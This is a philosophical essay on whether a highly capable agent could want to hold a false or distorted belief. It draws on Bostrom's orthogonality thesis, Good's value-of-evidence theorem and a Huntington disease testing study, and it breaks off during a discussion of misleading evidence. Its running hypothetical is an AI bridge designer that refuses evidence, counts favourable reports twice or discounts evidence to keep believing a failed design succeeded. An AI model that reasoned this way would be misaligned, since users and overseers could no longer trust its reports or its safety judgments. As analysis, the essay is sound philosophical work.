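# Whether capable agents could value holding false or distorted beliefs

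## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers of AI still debate whether an agent's intelligence limits what it can want. The usual examples are goals about things outside the agent's own mind, such as making as many paperclips as possible or counting the grains of sand on a beach. A less familiar example is an agent that wants to hold a particular belief whether or not it is true.

Suppose an AI system is very good at designing bridges. Its bridges stand up and come in under budget, and human engineers who check its load calculations find nothing to correct. The system wants to believe that its first design, a footbridge, succeeded. Confidence in its record may help it win clients, but it wants the belief for its own sake, and would want it just as much if the footbridge had cracked in its first winter and the town had pulled it down. Could such a system exist, and could it go on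 being good at designing bridges?

Many people keep a flattering picture of their early work and remain competent, so perhaps a machine could too. But an engineer who cannot admit that a bridge fell down seems likely to be bad at the job.

### Goals, beliefs and norms

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means. The bridge designer wants steel only because bridges need it, so steel is an instrumental goal. Agents often have instrumental reasons to be wrong or ignorant. For example, the truth may take too much effort to find out, or other people may reward a show of confidence. These cases are less puzzling because the agent would give up the error as soon as it stopped being useful. The designer's attachment to its footbridge serves no further purpose, so it would not end for that reason.

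According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to believe something is roughly to take it to be the case, and a believer need not be thinking about the matter at the time. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, add that someone who believes a claim is typically disposed to act as if it were true. If a designer prints "the footbridge succeeded" at the top of every report but avoids the joint that failed on the footbridge, it is doubtful that the designer believes the statement. A designer that did believe it would be at least somewhat inclined to use that joint again, which is why the belief might be dangerous.

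Belief also comes in degrees. An agent's credence in a claim is the probability it assigns to that claim. If the survey photographs show a collapsed deck, a designer that relied on them might have a credence of 0.01 that the footbridge succeeded. The designer that wants to believe its footbridge succeeded wants a credence nearer 0.99.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true if the world is the way the believer takes it to be, whereas a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way the agent desires. The designer's desire for the footbridge to stand is satisfied only if it stands, but a desire to *believe* that it stands could be satisfied by a change in the designer's mind, even if the bridge has collapsed.

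An epistemic norm is a standard for belief, for example, that an agent should proportion its credence to the evidence. Gélineau (2025), in *The true, the good and the justified*, describes epistemic norms as the ones that should govern how we form and revise beliefs. They are harder to distinguish from moral or prudential norms. A common answer is that they serve two special goals, getting true beliefs and avoiding false ones, but Berker argues against this answer in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*. Whether or not that answer is right, a credence of 0.99 that a bridge is intact breaks the norm about evidence when the photographs show the bridge in pieces. The designer breaks this norm on only one subject, and does so because it wants to.

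### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He means that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was, though he qualifies both parts of this claim with the words "more or less".

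This is a claim about what is possible. It does not predict which machines people will build, and Bostrom notes that it does not address how hard it would be to give a machine a chosen goal. The qualification leaves room for exceptions. Bostrom allows some, as does Stuart Armstrong, who defends a slightly narrower version of the thesis in *General purpose intelligence*.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids "rationality" on its own because some philosophers mean more by it. His example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which imagines a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would always choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit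 argues that this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but observes that the man might still be flawless at planning. He treats morality the same way. Even if there are moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp and act on, an agent might lack the faculty needed to do so and still be superb at getting what it wants. Bostrom is interested in what different kinds of system would do, and a system can be very powerful without meeting a philosopher's standard of rationality.

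This answers the objection that the bridge designer is irrational to want a belief regardless of its truth. The designer may be irrational, but it does not follow that it is unintelligent in Bostrom's sense. A second objection is harder to answer. Bostrom's definition of intelligence includes skill at prediction, and agents predict by drawing on their beliefs. A machine that wants paperclips can have perfectly accurate beliefs about paperclips, and will usually get more of them that way. The designer wants one of its own beliefs to stay fixed whatever the evidence, so its goal interferes, at least at one point, with what makes it intelligent. Goals and intelligence, the two axes of Bostrom's graph, seem not to be fully independent there. Bostrom mentions in passing that an agent may have final goals that involve being ignorant of certain facts. That is close to the designer's case, though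 the designer has to hold a belief rather than merely lack one.

### How to measure capability

Whether the designer is possible depends a good deal on what counts as being capable. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that an entity is intelligent, roughly, insofar as its actions are "likely to achieve what it wants", given what it has observed so far. This familiar definition is sensible for most purposes, but it makes the question too easy. A machine might have only one goal, to believe that its footbridge succeeded, and its makers might have fixed that belief in place on the first day. The machine cannot add, recognise a bridge or move. Yet it has everything it wants and can never lose it, so on a strict reading of the definition it has no room to improve and would rank above every living engineer.

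An agent can achieve its own goals either because it is highly skilled or because its goals are very easy to satisfy. A goal about one's own beliefs can be among the easiest to satisfy. Finding out whether such a goal is compatible with skill therefore requires a measure of skill that does not depend on the agent's own goals.

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, supply something close to it. Their definition, which *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still treats as one of the main ones, is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The important part is where the goals come from. In each round the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent sends back an action. What earns a reward is up to the environment. An agent's score in one environment is the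 total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V = \frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{i} r_i\right)$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward in round *i*, a number from 0 to 1. The discount rate γ, also between 0 and 1, gives later rounds less weight. **E** is the average over the ways the interaction might go, and Γ is the sum of all the weights; dividing by it keeps the score between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter treat this as an intermediate step, since they want a single measure that does not depend on a choice of γ.

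They assume that the agent is trying to maximise reward. But they formally define an agent as any rule that gives a probability for each possible next action, given the history so far. An agent can therefore have a score regardless of what it wants.

One of their examples, the Two Coins Game, shows the difference this makes. The player guesses how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins land. A correct guess wins both coins, for a reward of 1, and a wrong guess wins nothing. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so a player who always guesses one head averages 0.5 a round. A player who wants only to believe that it is winning, and does believe it, gets what it wants even if it always guesses two heads and averages 0.25. Another player with the same wish and belief who always guesses one head averages 0.5, the same as the first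 player, because the score depends only on the guesses.

The third player is a simpler version of the bridge designer. It may do worse if the coins are biased. Legg and Hutter point out that an intelligent player would notice the bias after a number of rounds and change its guess. A player convinced that it is winning may see no reason to change. Under a measure of this kind, the pleasant belief itself neither raises nor lowers the player's score, which falls only if the belief leads to worse guesses.

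A low score can still be a poor guide to what an agent could do, because an agent that does not care about the coins may guess badly for lack of trying. Harding and Sharadin observe in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that evaluating the capabilities of AI models has become a busy field, while the notion of having a capability has gone unexamined. Here it is enough to assume that the agent has some reason to try, as the bridge designer does if it wants good bridges as well as its one belief. Capability then means success across a wide range of tasks, by a standard that does not depend on the agent's own goals. This definition leaves open whether a very capable agent could have, among its final goals, holding a particular belief whether or not it is true.

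### Whether intelligence includes judging one's goals

Some writers would object that no such measure fully captures intelligence. Müller and Cannon distinguish *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal, from human *general* intelligence, which on their view includes the ability to step back from a goal and revise it. They accept the orthogonality thesis for the first and doubt it for the second. People reconsider their goals and sometimes drop them, they argue, so it would be strange if a machine that outdid people in every field could not. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) similarly suggests that working out which goals are worth pursuing could itself be a form of intelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a biological version of the objection, holding that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so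 evolved intelligence has values built into it. On views like these, a bridge designer with general intelligence might examine its fondness for the footbridge, judge it silly and give it up.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence can be seen as instrumental. An agent deciding whether to change its goal needs some way to judge which goal is better, and it has its current goal to judge by. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will judge each choice by how many paperclips it leads to, and so will usually keep that goal. The designer would presumably keep its wish for the same reason, since without the wish it would be less likely to go on believing in the footbridge. Häggström admits that his reply would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently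 intelligent agent would discover and be moved to follow.

Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, largely agrees with Häggström and says that to undermine the thesis, critics would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. The bridge designer example raises the reverse possibility, that an agent must *lack* certain final goals to have certain abilities.

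The dispute over the word "intelligence" matters less for this question than it may seem. If reflecting on one's goals helps with building bridges, both sides can see the benefit in the bridges. But Häggström also writes that intelligence involves avoiding false propositions as well as arriving at true ones, so a more intelligent agent may be less able to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. On that account, a false belief about the footbridge counts slightly against the designer's intelligence, even if every later bridge stands. If intelligence is measured by tasks, the belief counts against it only to the extent that it harms the work.

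### The parity challenge

Some opponents of the orthogonality thesis make an argument called the parity challenge. Its premise is that epistemic norms bind every capable agent, whatever its goals. On this view, an agent ought to proportion its credence to the evidence whether it wants paperclips or world peace. They conclude that some practical norms, which are standards for what to do or want, may also bind every capable agent.

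An agent that values a false belief would be evidence against that premise. When the bridge designer disregards the photographs and keeps believing in its footbridge, it gets something it wants as an end in itself. If its other bridges are as good as ever, it has not failed at any task either. Anyone who says it should still have believed the photographs must explain why without appealing to the designer's goals or competence.

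## Goals about one's own beliefs, and what they do to the value of evidence

The bridge designer wants to believe that its footbridge succeeded. This is a belief-dependent goal, a final goal whose satisfaction depends on what the agent itself believes. There are several easily confused goals of this type. An agent would treat evidence differently depending on which it had, so they don't all threaten its competence in the same way.

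### Four goals about belief

An agent might want to be ignorant of something. A designer with this goal would rather not know whether the footbridge stood, much as a film-goer would rather not know the ending. The designer has no preferred answer, so learning that the bridge was in perfect condition would frustrate its goal as much as learning that it had collapsed. Bostrom includes final goals that involve ignorance among the reasons an agent might prefer to know less, along with others such as the time and storage that knowledge takes up. He thinks that people, too, may value some kinds of ignorance for their own sake.

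The bridge designer instead wants to believe a given claim whether or not it is true. A message that the footbridge was in perfect condition would satisfy this goal. If the message were accurate, the designer would have the belief it wants without being mistaken, so the goal carries a risk of error but does not require it.

An agent might also have the stranger goal of believing something *because* it is false. If it only wants to have some false belief or other, it almost certainly has one already. Suppose it holds 1,000 beliefs, each with a credence of 0.99, and that 99 in every 100 beliefs of this kind are true. About ten of its beliefs are then false, and if the beliefs are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The agent would never need to do anything about its goal, and could reason as carefully as it liked.

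The goal is much harder to achieve when it concerns one particular claim, and an agent that achieves it can't be sure that it has. Let *c* be the designer's credence that the footbridge is standing. Suppose the designer scores *c* if the bridge has fallen and nothing if it is standing, so that it does well by being confidently wrong. By its own estimate, the chance that the bridge has fallen is 1 − *c*, so it expects to score *c*(1 − *c*). This is about 0.01 when its credence is 0.99, and it peaks at 0.25 when its credence is 0.5. If the bridge has in fact fallen, an engineer at the site can see that a designer with a credence of 0.99 is scoring 0.99, but the designer can't find this out without losing its confidence.

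An agent can also want to reason in a biased way, for instance by counting every favourable report twice. This goal concerns how the agent reaches its beliefs, not which beliefs it reaches. If the footbridge is standing, double-counting only makes the designer too sure of something true. An agent with no bias can still form a false belief if someone gives it a forged inspection report.

### Wanting the belief or wanting the comfort

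People who want to believe that an illness will pass may want the belief only for the calm it brings, which makes it an instrumental goal. One way to tell is to imagine a harmless drug that gives the same calm to someone who knows the truth. Someone who wanted only the calm could take the drug and give up the belief, while someone who wanted the belief for its own sake would still want it after taking the drug.

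The bridge designer belongs with the people for whom the drug is not enough. But where there is no such drug, the two kinds of agent behave in much the same way, because both do better or worse as their credence rises or falls. One formula can therefore describe both:

$$U = m + h(c)$$

Here *U* is the agent's utility, a number measuring how well things go by the agent's own goals. The material payoff *m* covers everything the agent wants from the world outside its mind, such as bridges that stand up. The term *h*(*c*) is the value the agent places on having credence *c* in the comforting claim. For an agent that cares only about bridges, *h*(*c*) is always zero.

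Economists have built similar theories for people. Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended the standard theory of choice to include people's feelings about an uncertain future. A patient may spend weeks in hope or dread while waiting for a diagnosis, and in their theory those feelings matter to how good a choice is for the patient. Caplin and Leahy show that such feelings can lead people to make plans they later no longer want to follow. Their theory is about comfort during a wait that ends when the awaited event arrives, but the designer's belief is about a bridge it has already built, so it may never have to find out whether the belief is true.

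### Why free evidence normally cannot hurt

The term *h*(*c*) breaks a well-known result in decision theory. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who reasons well should never prefer to ignore free evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a forerunner of this result in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and says that Frank Ramsey had anticipated it in an unpublished note.

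Suppose the designer has not yet learned whether the footbridge is standing, and has a credence of 0.5 that it is. It must choose a joint for a new bridge. Reusing the footbridge's cheap joint is worth 1 if the footbridge is standing and 0 if it fell. A heavier joint is worth 0.6 either way. Without more evidence, the designer should use the heavier joint, because 0.6 is more than the cheap joint's expected value of 0.5.

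Now someone offers it clear photographs of the footbridge for free. If they show the bridge standing, the designer will use the cheap joint and get 1. If they show a collapse, it will use the heavy joint and get 0.6. The designer thinks these outcomes equally likely, so it expects 0.8 if it looks, and the photographs are worth 0.2 to it.

Good's proof generalises this. Write *A*ⱼ for the acts the agent can choose from, *S*ᵢ for the states the world might be in, and *E*ₖ for the ways the evidence might turn out. After learning *E*ₖ, the agent's expected utility for an act is the average of what the act would bring in each state, weighted by the agent's new credences:

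$$EU(A_j \mid E_k) = \sum_i P(S_i \mid E_k)\, U(A_j, S_i)$$

An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each way the evidence turns out. An agent that doesn't look must choose a single act to cover all of them. So

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\, \max_j EU(A_j \mid E_k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k P(E_k)\, EU(A_j \mid E_k)$$

The left side is the value of looking at the evidence before acting. The right side is the value of acting now, because averaging over the possible evidence gives the act's ordinary expected utility. The left side can't be smaller, since an agent that has looked can still do whatever it would have done without looking. It is larger if there is some chance that the evidence will make a different act better.

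The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule, which means that its new credence in a claim equals its old credence in that claim given the evidence. It also assumes that looking uses up nothing the agent values and does not itself change whether the bridge is standing. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved the same result for an agent that learns from uncertain information, such as a glimpse of the bridge in poor light. But some restrictions are necessary, and *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes the unrestricted conclusion as "clearly false".

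The expression *U*(*A*ⱼ, *S*ᵢ) doesn't fit the bridge designer, because it makes utility depend only on the agent's action and the state of the world, while the designer also cares about one of its own beliefs. After seeing the photographs, the designer can ignore them when it chooses a joint. But if it updates by Bayes' rule, it can't ignore them when it forms its beliefs. The argument that it could always carry on as if it had not looked therefore fails.

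Bostrom writes in a footnote that formal models imply information never has negative value, but that these models rely on idealisations that often fail in the real world. One is that knowledge has no final value, so agents want it only for its uses. Another is that agents are not transparent to one another. If a rival could read an agent's mind, for example, the agent might do better not to know its own lowest price.

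A defender of the theorem could reply that the photographs are not free, since they may take away the designer's comfort. That would keep the theorem true, but it only redescribes the case. The designer would still turn down photographs that cost no money and could only improve its bridges.

### How much evidence the designer would refuse

An agent that updates by Bayes' rule can't expect evidence to push its credence in a particular direction. If *H* is the comforting claim, then

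$$\sum_k P(E_k)\, P(H \mid E_k) = P(H)$$

The left side is the average of the credences the agent might end up with, and the right side is its current credence. If the designer expected the photographs to make it more confident, it would already have a reason to be so. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

Someone who knows the truth will expect the designer's credence to move toward it on average. Suppose that the photographs are blurred and give the right answer only 80% of the time. The designer's credence that the bridge is standing will go from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2. The designer considers these equally likely, so it expects an average of 0.5. An engineer who knows that the bridge fell expects a picture of a collapse 80% of the time, and so expects the designer's credence to average 0.32. A contributor to the discussion of *The Principle of Predicted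 Improvement* calls this the "drift toward the truth". The designer can expect such a drift too, but it doesn't know in which direction.

Whether the designer minds looking at the photographs depends on the shape of *h*. If *h*(*c*) = *c*, equal increases in confidence add equal comfort. The comfort it expects after looking then equals its comfort before, so comfort gives it no reason to seek or avoid the evidence. Like an ordinary agent, it will look whenever the photographs might improve its choice of joint.

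Now suppose that *h*(*c*) is the square root of *c*. Early increases in confidence then add more comfort than later ones, and a credence of 0.25 already gives half the maximum comfort. At a credence of 0.5, not looking gives a comfort of about 0.707. Clear photographs will move the credence to 1 or 0, for an average comfort of 0.5. Looking therefore lowers the designer's expected comfort by 0.207, and it will refuse to look unless it gains more than that from acting better. The gain in the example was 0.2, so it refuses.

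With the blurred photographs, however, the designer uses the cheap joint and expects 0.8 if they show the bridge standing, and uses the heavy joint and gets 0.6 if they show a collapse.

| What the designer sees | Expected material payoff | Expected comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.600 | 0.707 | 1.307 |
| Blurred photographs | 0.700 | 0.671 | 1.371 |
| Clear photographs | 0.800 | 0.500 | 1.300 |

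If the designer had to pick one row, it would choose the blurred photographs, because it wants some evidence but not enough to settle the matter. Its preferences also depend on the stakes. If the heavy joint were worth only 0.5, clear photographs would improve the material payoff by 0.25, and the designer would prefer them to no photographs.

If the curve flattens as it rises, as the square root does, evidence that might change the agent's credence lowers its expected comfort. If the curve steepens, such evidence raises it. For example, if *h*(*c*) is the square of *c*, a credence of 0.5 is worth 0.25, while seeing clear photographs is worth 0.5 on average. A designer with this goal would give up resources to see the photographs even if it never had to build another bridge. So a belief-dependent goal can make an agent too curious as well as not curious enough.

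Avoiding evidence is also a poor way to protect a firm belief, because a confident agent has little reason to fear the evidence. With the square-root curve and a credence of 0.99, the designer's comfort is about 0.995, and it expects an average of 0.99 if it looks. By its own estimate, looking would lower its comfort by only about 0.005, so it would agree to look for the sake of a very small improvement in its next bridge. If the footbridge has fallen, clear photographs will then take away all of its comfort.

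### What an agent cannot get by reasoning well

An agent can value ignorance and still update flawlessly on the evidence it has. A designer that turns down the photographs and keeps its credence at 0.5 will build slightly worse bridges than it could have, but it has made no mistake in its reasoning, because 0.5 is the right credence given its evidence.

If the designer wants to be confident, it cannot choose evidence that raises its expected credence, because that always equals its present credence. But it can look for evidence that will *probably* raise its credence. For instance, a test might have ten chances in eleven of raising its credence from 0.5 to 0.55 and one chance in eleven of dropping it to zero, which keeps the average at 0.5.

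Such a test could help a designer that cares about reaching some threshold. Suppose it counts as believing the footbridge still stands only if its credence is at least 0.9. Starting from 0.5, its chance of getting there through well-chosen evidence is at most 0.5 divided by 0.9, or about 56%, since any higher chance would raise its average later credence above 0.5. If it has already seen the ruins and has a credence of 0.01, its chance is at most 1 in 90. The designer can't change whether the bridge fell last winter, but it could become more confident in a claim about the future by making the claim true, for example by strengthening a bridge it wants to believe will last.

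The designer can raise its expected credence from the same evidence only by departing from Bayes' rule. Suppose it looks at the blurred photographs but counts a favourable picture twice. A picture of a standing bridge then raises its credence to 0.94 instead of 0.8, while a picture of a collapse still lowers it to 0.2. Its average credence after looking is 0.57, up from 0.5. Its average comfort is 0.709, slightly more than the 0.707 it would have had without looking.

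This designer has no need to avoid the photographs, which used to reduce its comfort and now slightly increase it. But its credences have become unreliable. When it is 94% confident that the bridge is standing, the bridge is standing only 80% of the time. A designer that wants a higher credence than the evidence supports has to reason badly at some point, unlike one that values ignorance, which can reason perfectly about whatever it has allowed itself to see.

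### People at risk of Huntington disease

People at risk of Huntington disease face a choice much like the designer's, with far more at stake. The disease is an inherited brain disorder that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50. It causes involuntary movements, impaired thinking and psychiatric problems, and leads to death about 20 years after it starts. The child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and everyone who inherits it eventually develops the disease. There is no cure, but since 1993 a blood test has been able to show for certain whether someone carries the mutation.

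*Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2012) finds that people with a more limited life expectancy complete less education and job training. Because a genetic test for Huntington's disease can inform such decisions, Good's theorem suggests that most people at risk should want the test if it is cheap enough. But *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) reports that few people take it before they have symptoms, and that those who don't are optimistic about their chances.

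Their data come from 1,001 people at about 40 sites in the United States and Canada who knew they were at risk and had not been tested when they joined. The study began in 1999 and followed them for up to about ten years. At visits roughly nine months apart, participants rated their chance of carrying the mutation from 0 to 100. Clinicians examined them for signs of the disease but did not tell them the results. Participants also reported life events such as pregnancy, divorce and retirement.

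Over the ten years, about 7% took the test, and only about 5% did so before showing any signs of the disease. The laboratory fee was $200 to $300, or perhaps twice that with the consultations that most centres require. Only 20% of participants called the financial cost an important reason for not testing, and 8% said the same of the time it took, while 60% said a preference for living with uncertainty was an important reason. In Canada, where national health care removes the worry about losing insurance, people were only slightly more likely to take the test.

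A preference for not knowing could explain these figures, but not the participants' inaccurate beliefs about their own risk. Someone can decline the test and still have an accurate view of the odds, like the designer that refuses the photographs and keeps its credence at 0.5. Among untested people in whom clinicians saw certain signs of the disease, the average estimate of their own risk was 52%, and 11% of them said there was no chance that they carried the mutation. Across the whole group, Oster and colleagues found that people's stated risk rose by only about one point for every ten-point rise in their actual risk.

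People can miss early signs in themselves, so it would be unfair to expect them to know everything the clinicians knew. The researchers allowed for this when they calculated actual risk, and the gap remained. They also considered whether the disease itself had confused people, but those with mild signs also failed to update, and confusion would not consistently make people too hopeful.

The participants also seemed to act on their optimism. People who knew they carried the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire in a given year as people who knew they did not. They were also more likely to divorce, to make major changes to their finances or recreation, and to become pregnant, though the sample for pregnancy was very small. Untested people behaved almost exactly like people who knew they did not carry the mutation, although their behaviour should have fallen between the two groups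 if they had been acting on the true odds. Even among untested people with more than a 90% chance of carrying the mutation, only retirement showed any sign of a shift.

This evidence about behaviour is weaker than the evidence about stated beliefs. People who choose to take a test may differ in other ways from people who don't, and people who carry on as before may merely be putting off a decision. If retiring too early is much worse than retiring too late, people with accurate beliefs might also sensibly wait. Oster and colleagues calculate that retiring too early would have to be at least nine times as bad as retiring too late to explain the behaviour they saw. They asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire too early or too late, and asked the same about having children. The answers divided fairly evenly, though they accept that this small survey doesn't settle the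 matter.

They also compare their data with a theory in which people dislike bad news but keep accurate beliefs. That theory fits less well because it can't account for the optimism and needs the same lopsided costs to explain the behaviour. They prefer a model in which untested people in effect choose hopeful beliefs to feel better about the future, at the risk of worse decisions later. The belief in that model is a means to comfort, and the study can't show whether any participants also wanted it for its own sake.

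On the same model, a person who has taken a perfectly accurate test can no longer choose what to believe. Oster and colleagues suggest that a less accurate test might be more attractive because it would leave people some room for hope. The designer had a different reason for preferring blurred photographs to clear ones. It updated correctly on the blurred ones but stood to lose less from them.

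## How an agent could bring itself to believe something false

In the model that Oster and colleagues prefer, people at risk of Huntington disease in effect choose a hopeful belief. It is not obvious how anyone could do that. An agent that designs bridges, for example, has no reason to try to make itself more confident in its footbridge unless it sees that the evidence is against the design. It has to know what the photographs show in order to form this plan, but the plan succeeds only if it stops believing what they show.

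### The paradox of intended self-deception

Philosophers have often modelled self-deception on lying, where a liar knows the truth and tries to make someone else believe the opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*, this model seems to produce two paradoxes when the liar and the victim are the same person. The "static" paradox is about the self-deceiver's state of mind, since the designer would have to believe both that the bridge fell and that it is standing. The "dynamic" paradox is about the process, since a lie usually fails if the victim knows about it, and self-deceivers would know about the lie because they planned it.

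The philosopher Donald Davidson accepted that self-deceivers hold contradictory beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* explains that he thought this possible as long as the mind keeps the two beliefs apart. Someone can believe that the bridge fell, and also believe that it is standing, without ever believing the single claim that it fell and is standing. Davidson denied that such a mind contains two agents, and compared it to a brain with "a perhaps self-inflicted lobotomy". His account handles the static paradox better than the dynamic one, because some part of the mind still has to separate the two beliefs and must know which one to hide.

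Alfred Mele avoids both paradoxes by dropping the comparison with lying. On his account in *Emotion and Desire in Self-Deception*, people deceive themselves if they acquire a false belief in a suitably biased way, even if they did not intend to and never believed the truth. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, gives the example of a businesswoman who sees signs that her business will fail, maintains that things are picking up, and takes out a loan. Van Leeuwen requires slightly more than Mele, because his self-deceiver must be aware at some level of the information that points to the truth. But the businesswoman could still explain away each bad sign as it came, without planning to mislead herself.

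Mele's account fits ordinary life well, but it implies that skewed reasoning does not show a final goal about beliefs. He leaves open that emotion sometimes biases people without any motivation being involved. Even when a wish causes the bias, it may be a wish about the world. Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, describes wishful thinking, roughly, as holding a belief because things would be better if it were *true*, which differs from holding it because things would be better if one *held* it. The businesswoman presumably wants her business to survive, but the bridge designer wants the belief itself, so it might plan to acquire that belief, which Mele's self-deceivers don't need to do.

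### Believing at will

The simplest plan would be for the agent to decide to believe in the footbridge and immediately believe in it. Bernard Williams argued in "Deciding to Believe" that no agent could do this, because belief aims at truth. He thought the inability to blush at will, by contrast, was only a fact about people.

A Harvard seminar handout, *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), finds two arguments in Williams's key passage. The first concerns the moment before the decision. Acquiring a belief at will means acquiring it whether or not it is true, and an agent that did this with full awareness could hardly think of the result as a belief, since beliefs purport to represent reality. The second concerns the time afterwards. The designer would believe that the bridge was standing while knowing that it had acquired this belief without regard to its truth. Williams thought no agent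 could do both, so no agent could know that it had acquired any of its current beliefs at will. He doubted that an agent could know it had an ability if it always had to think it had not used it.

Neither argument is conclusive. The handout suggests that the first one equivocates. "Choosing to believe something irrespective of its truth" might mean choosing a belief that would itself take no account of the truth, which does sound incoherent, or choosing an ordinary belief without checking whether it is true, which is all the designer wants. Against the second argument, the handout points out that people know they can forget things, even though nobody can know of a particular fact that they currently can't recall it. But forgetting is not an action, as the handout adds, so perhaps we should expect to know more about what we can decide to do.

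Even if Williams is right, he rules out only believing something at will. Someone who can't blush at will can still walk into a situation that will make them blush. Blaise Pascal, who argued that believing in God is in people's interest, advised those who could not believe to join in religious ritual and imitate believers until they believed.

Kelly argues that a belief acquired in this way does not rest on the reason for acquiring it. He imagines an agnostic who thinks religious belief would benefit her, follows Pascal's advice and becomes convinced. A despot then seizes power and begins persecuting believers. She will typically go on believing, even though she can see that her belief is now a liability. If the despot had arrived while she was still trying to believe, she would have stopped trying. The expected benefit was her reason for trying to believe, not her reason for thinking that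 God exists. Kelly concludes that practical reasons can make it rational to bring about a belief but can't make the belief itself rational. He admits that he has no full theory of what it is for a belief to rest on a reason, and claims only to have shifted the burden of argument to his opponents.

If Kelly is right, the designer's goal can start a process that produces the belief, but it can't sustain the belief afterwards, so the designer also needs some way to protect the belief from evidence.

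### Choosing which evidence to meet

An agent can sometimes get a belief it wants by finding good evidence for it. Kelly borrows an example from Richard Feldman in which someone will pay you a large sum to believe that your office lights are on, and you can earn the money by switching them on. Kelly also mentions a nervous parent who can't sleep until a phone call confirms that a child has arrived safely. Nobody reasons badly or deceives themselves in either case.

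Kelly also describes a policy that he expects would skew an agent's beliefs toward the ones it wants, even though each belief is rational at every moment. The agent investigates subjects on which the evidence is unfavourable, hoping that more evidence will help, and leaves alone those on which the evidence is already favourable.

Selective testing can increase the number of claims an agent believes, even though the agent can't expect evidence to raise its credence. Suppose the designer would like to believe twenty claims about its past work, and counts as believing a claim if its credence is at least 0.9. It has a credence of 0.9 in ten of them and 0.3 in the other ten. If it runs a decisive test on each of the doubtful ten, it can expect three to come out true. It would then expect to hold thirteen of the beliefs it wants instead of ten, but its expected average credence across the twenty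 would still be 0.6. If it tested all twenty, it would expect to hold only twelve. The difference of one equals the number of false beliefs it expects to have among the ten claims it left untested.

This method uses genuine evidence and produces credences that fit it. It fails when the designer wants to hold a particular belief but has already seen strong evidence against it. The designer can look for more evidence, but if the bridge has fallen, the designer is unlikely to find any that supports the belief.

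Philosophers disagree about whether avoiding evidence is a fault in reasoning. In *The Toxin and the Dogmatist*, Beddor considers someone who hires an "epistemic bodyguard" to keep away evidence against something they know. He uses Good's theorem to argue that this is normally irrational. The theorem does not cover the designer, because the designer values holding its belief as well as its bridges. But Beddor also uses Graham Oddie's version, in which the agent aims to be accurate rather than to get what it wants.

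One way to measure inaccuracy is with a penalty equal to the squared difference between a credence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. If the designer's credence about the footbridge is 0.5, its penalty is 0.25 whatever has happened. Looking at the blurred photographs would move its credence to 0.8 or 0.2 and lower its expected penalty to 0.16. Clear photographs would lower the penalty to zero. By this standard the designer should look, even if it would be less comfortable afterwards.

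Kelly and Beddor are partly judging different things. Kelly asks whether the agent's beliefs fit the evidence it has, while Beddor asks whether the agent should have turned down more evidence. Beddor also allows exceptions in which avoiding evidence can be rational, such as not reading BuzzFeed if you know that you give too much credence to anything you read there. It may also be rational if you are especially averse to the risk of being misled, though he notes that philosophers dispute whether rational agents can have that attitude.

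### Weighing evidence unevenly

A designer that can't avoid the photographs might try to discount them, and one argument seems to justify this. Suppose the designer knows that its footbridge is standing. Any evidence against this is misleading, because the belief is true. The designer should ignore misleading evidence, so it resolves now to ignore any contrary evidence it is shown later. Beddor traces this reasoning to Saul Kripke and Gilbert Harman. It would let the designer protect a belief without first finding out that the belief is false.

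Harman replies that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Suppose that knowing something requires a credence of at least 0.95, and that the designer's credence that the bridge is standing is 0.96. One blurred photograph that appears to show a collapse lowers that credence to about 0.86. The designer no longer knows that the bridge is standing, so the designer no longer knows that the photograph is misleading.

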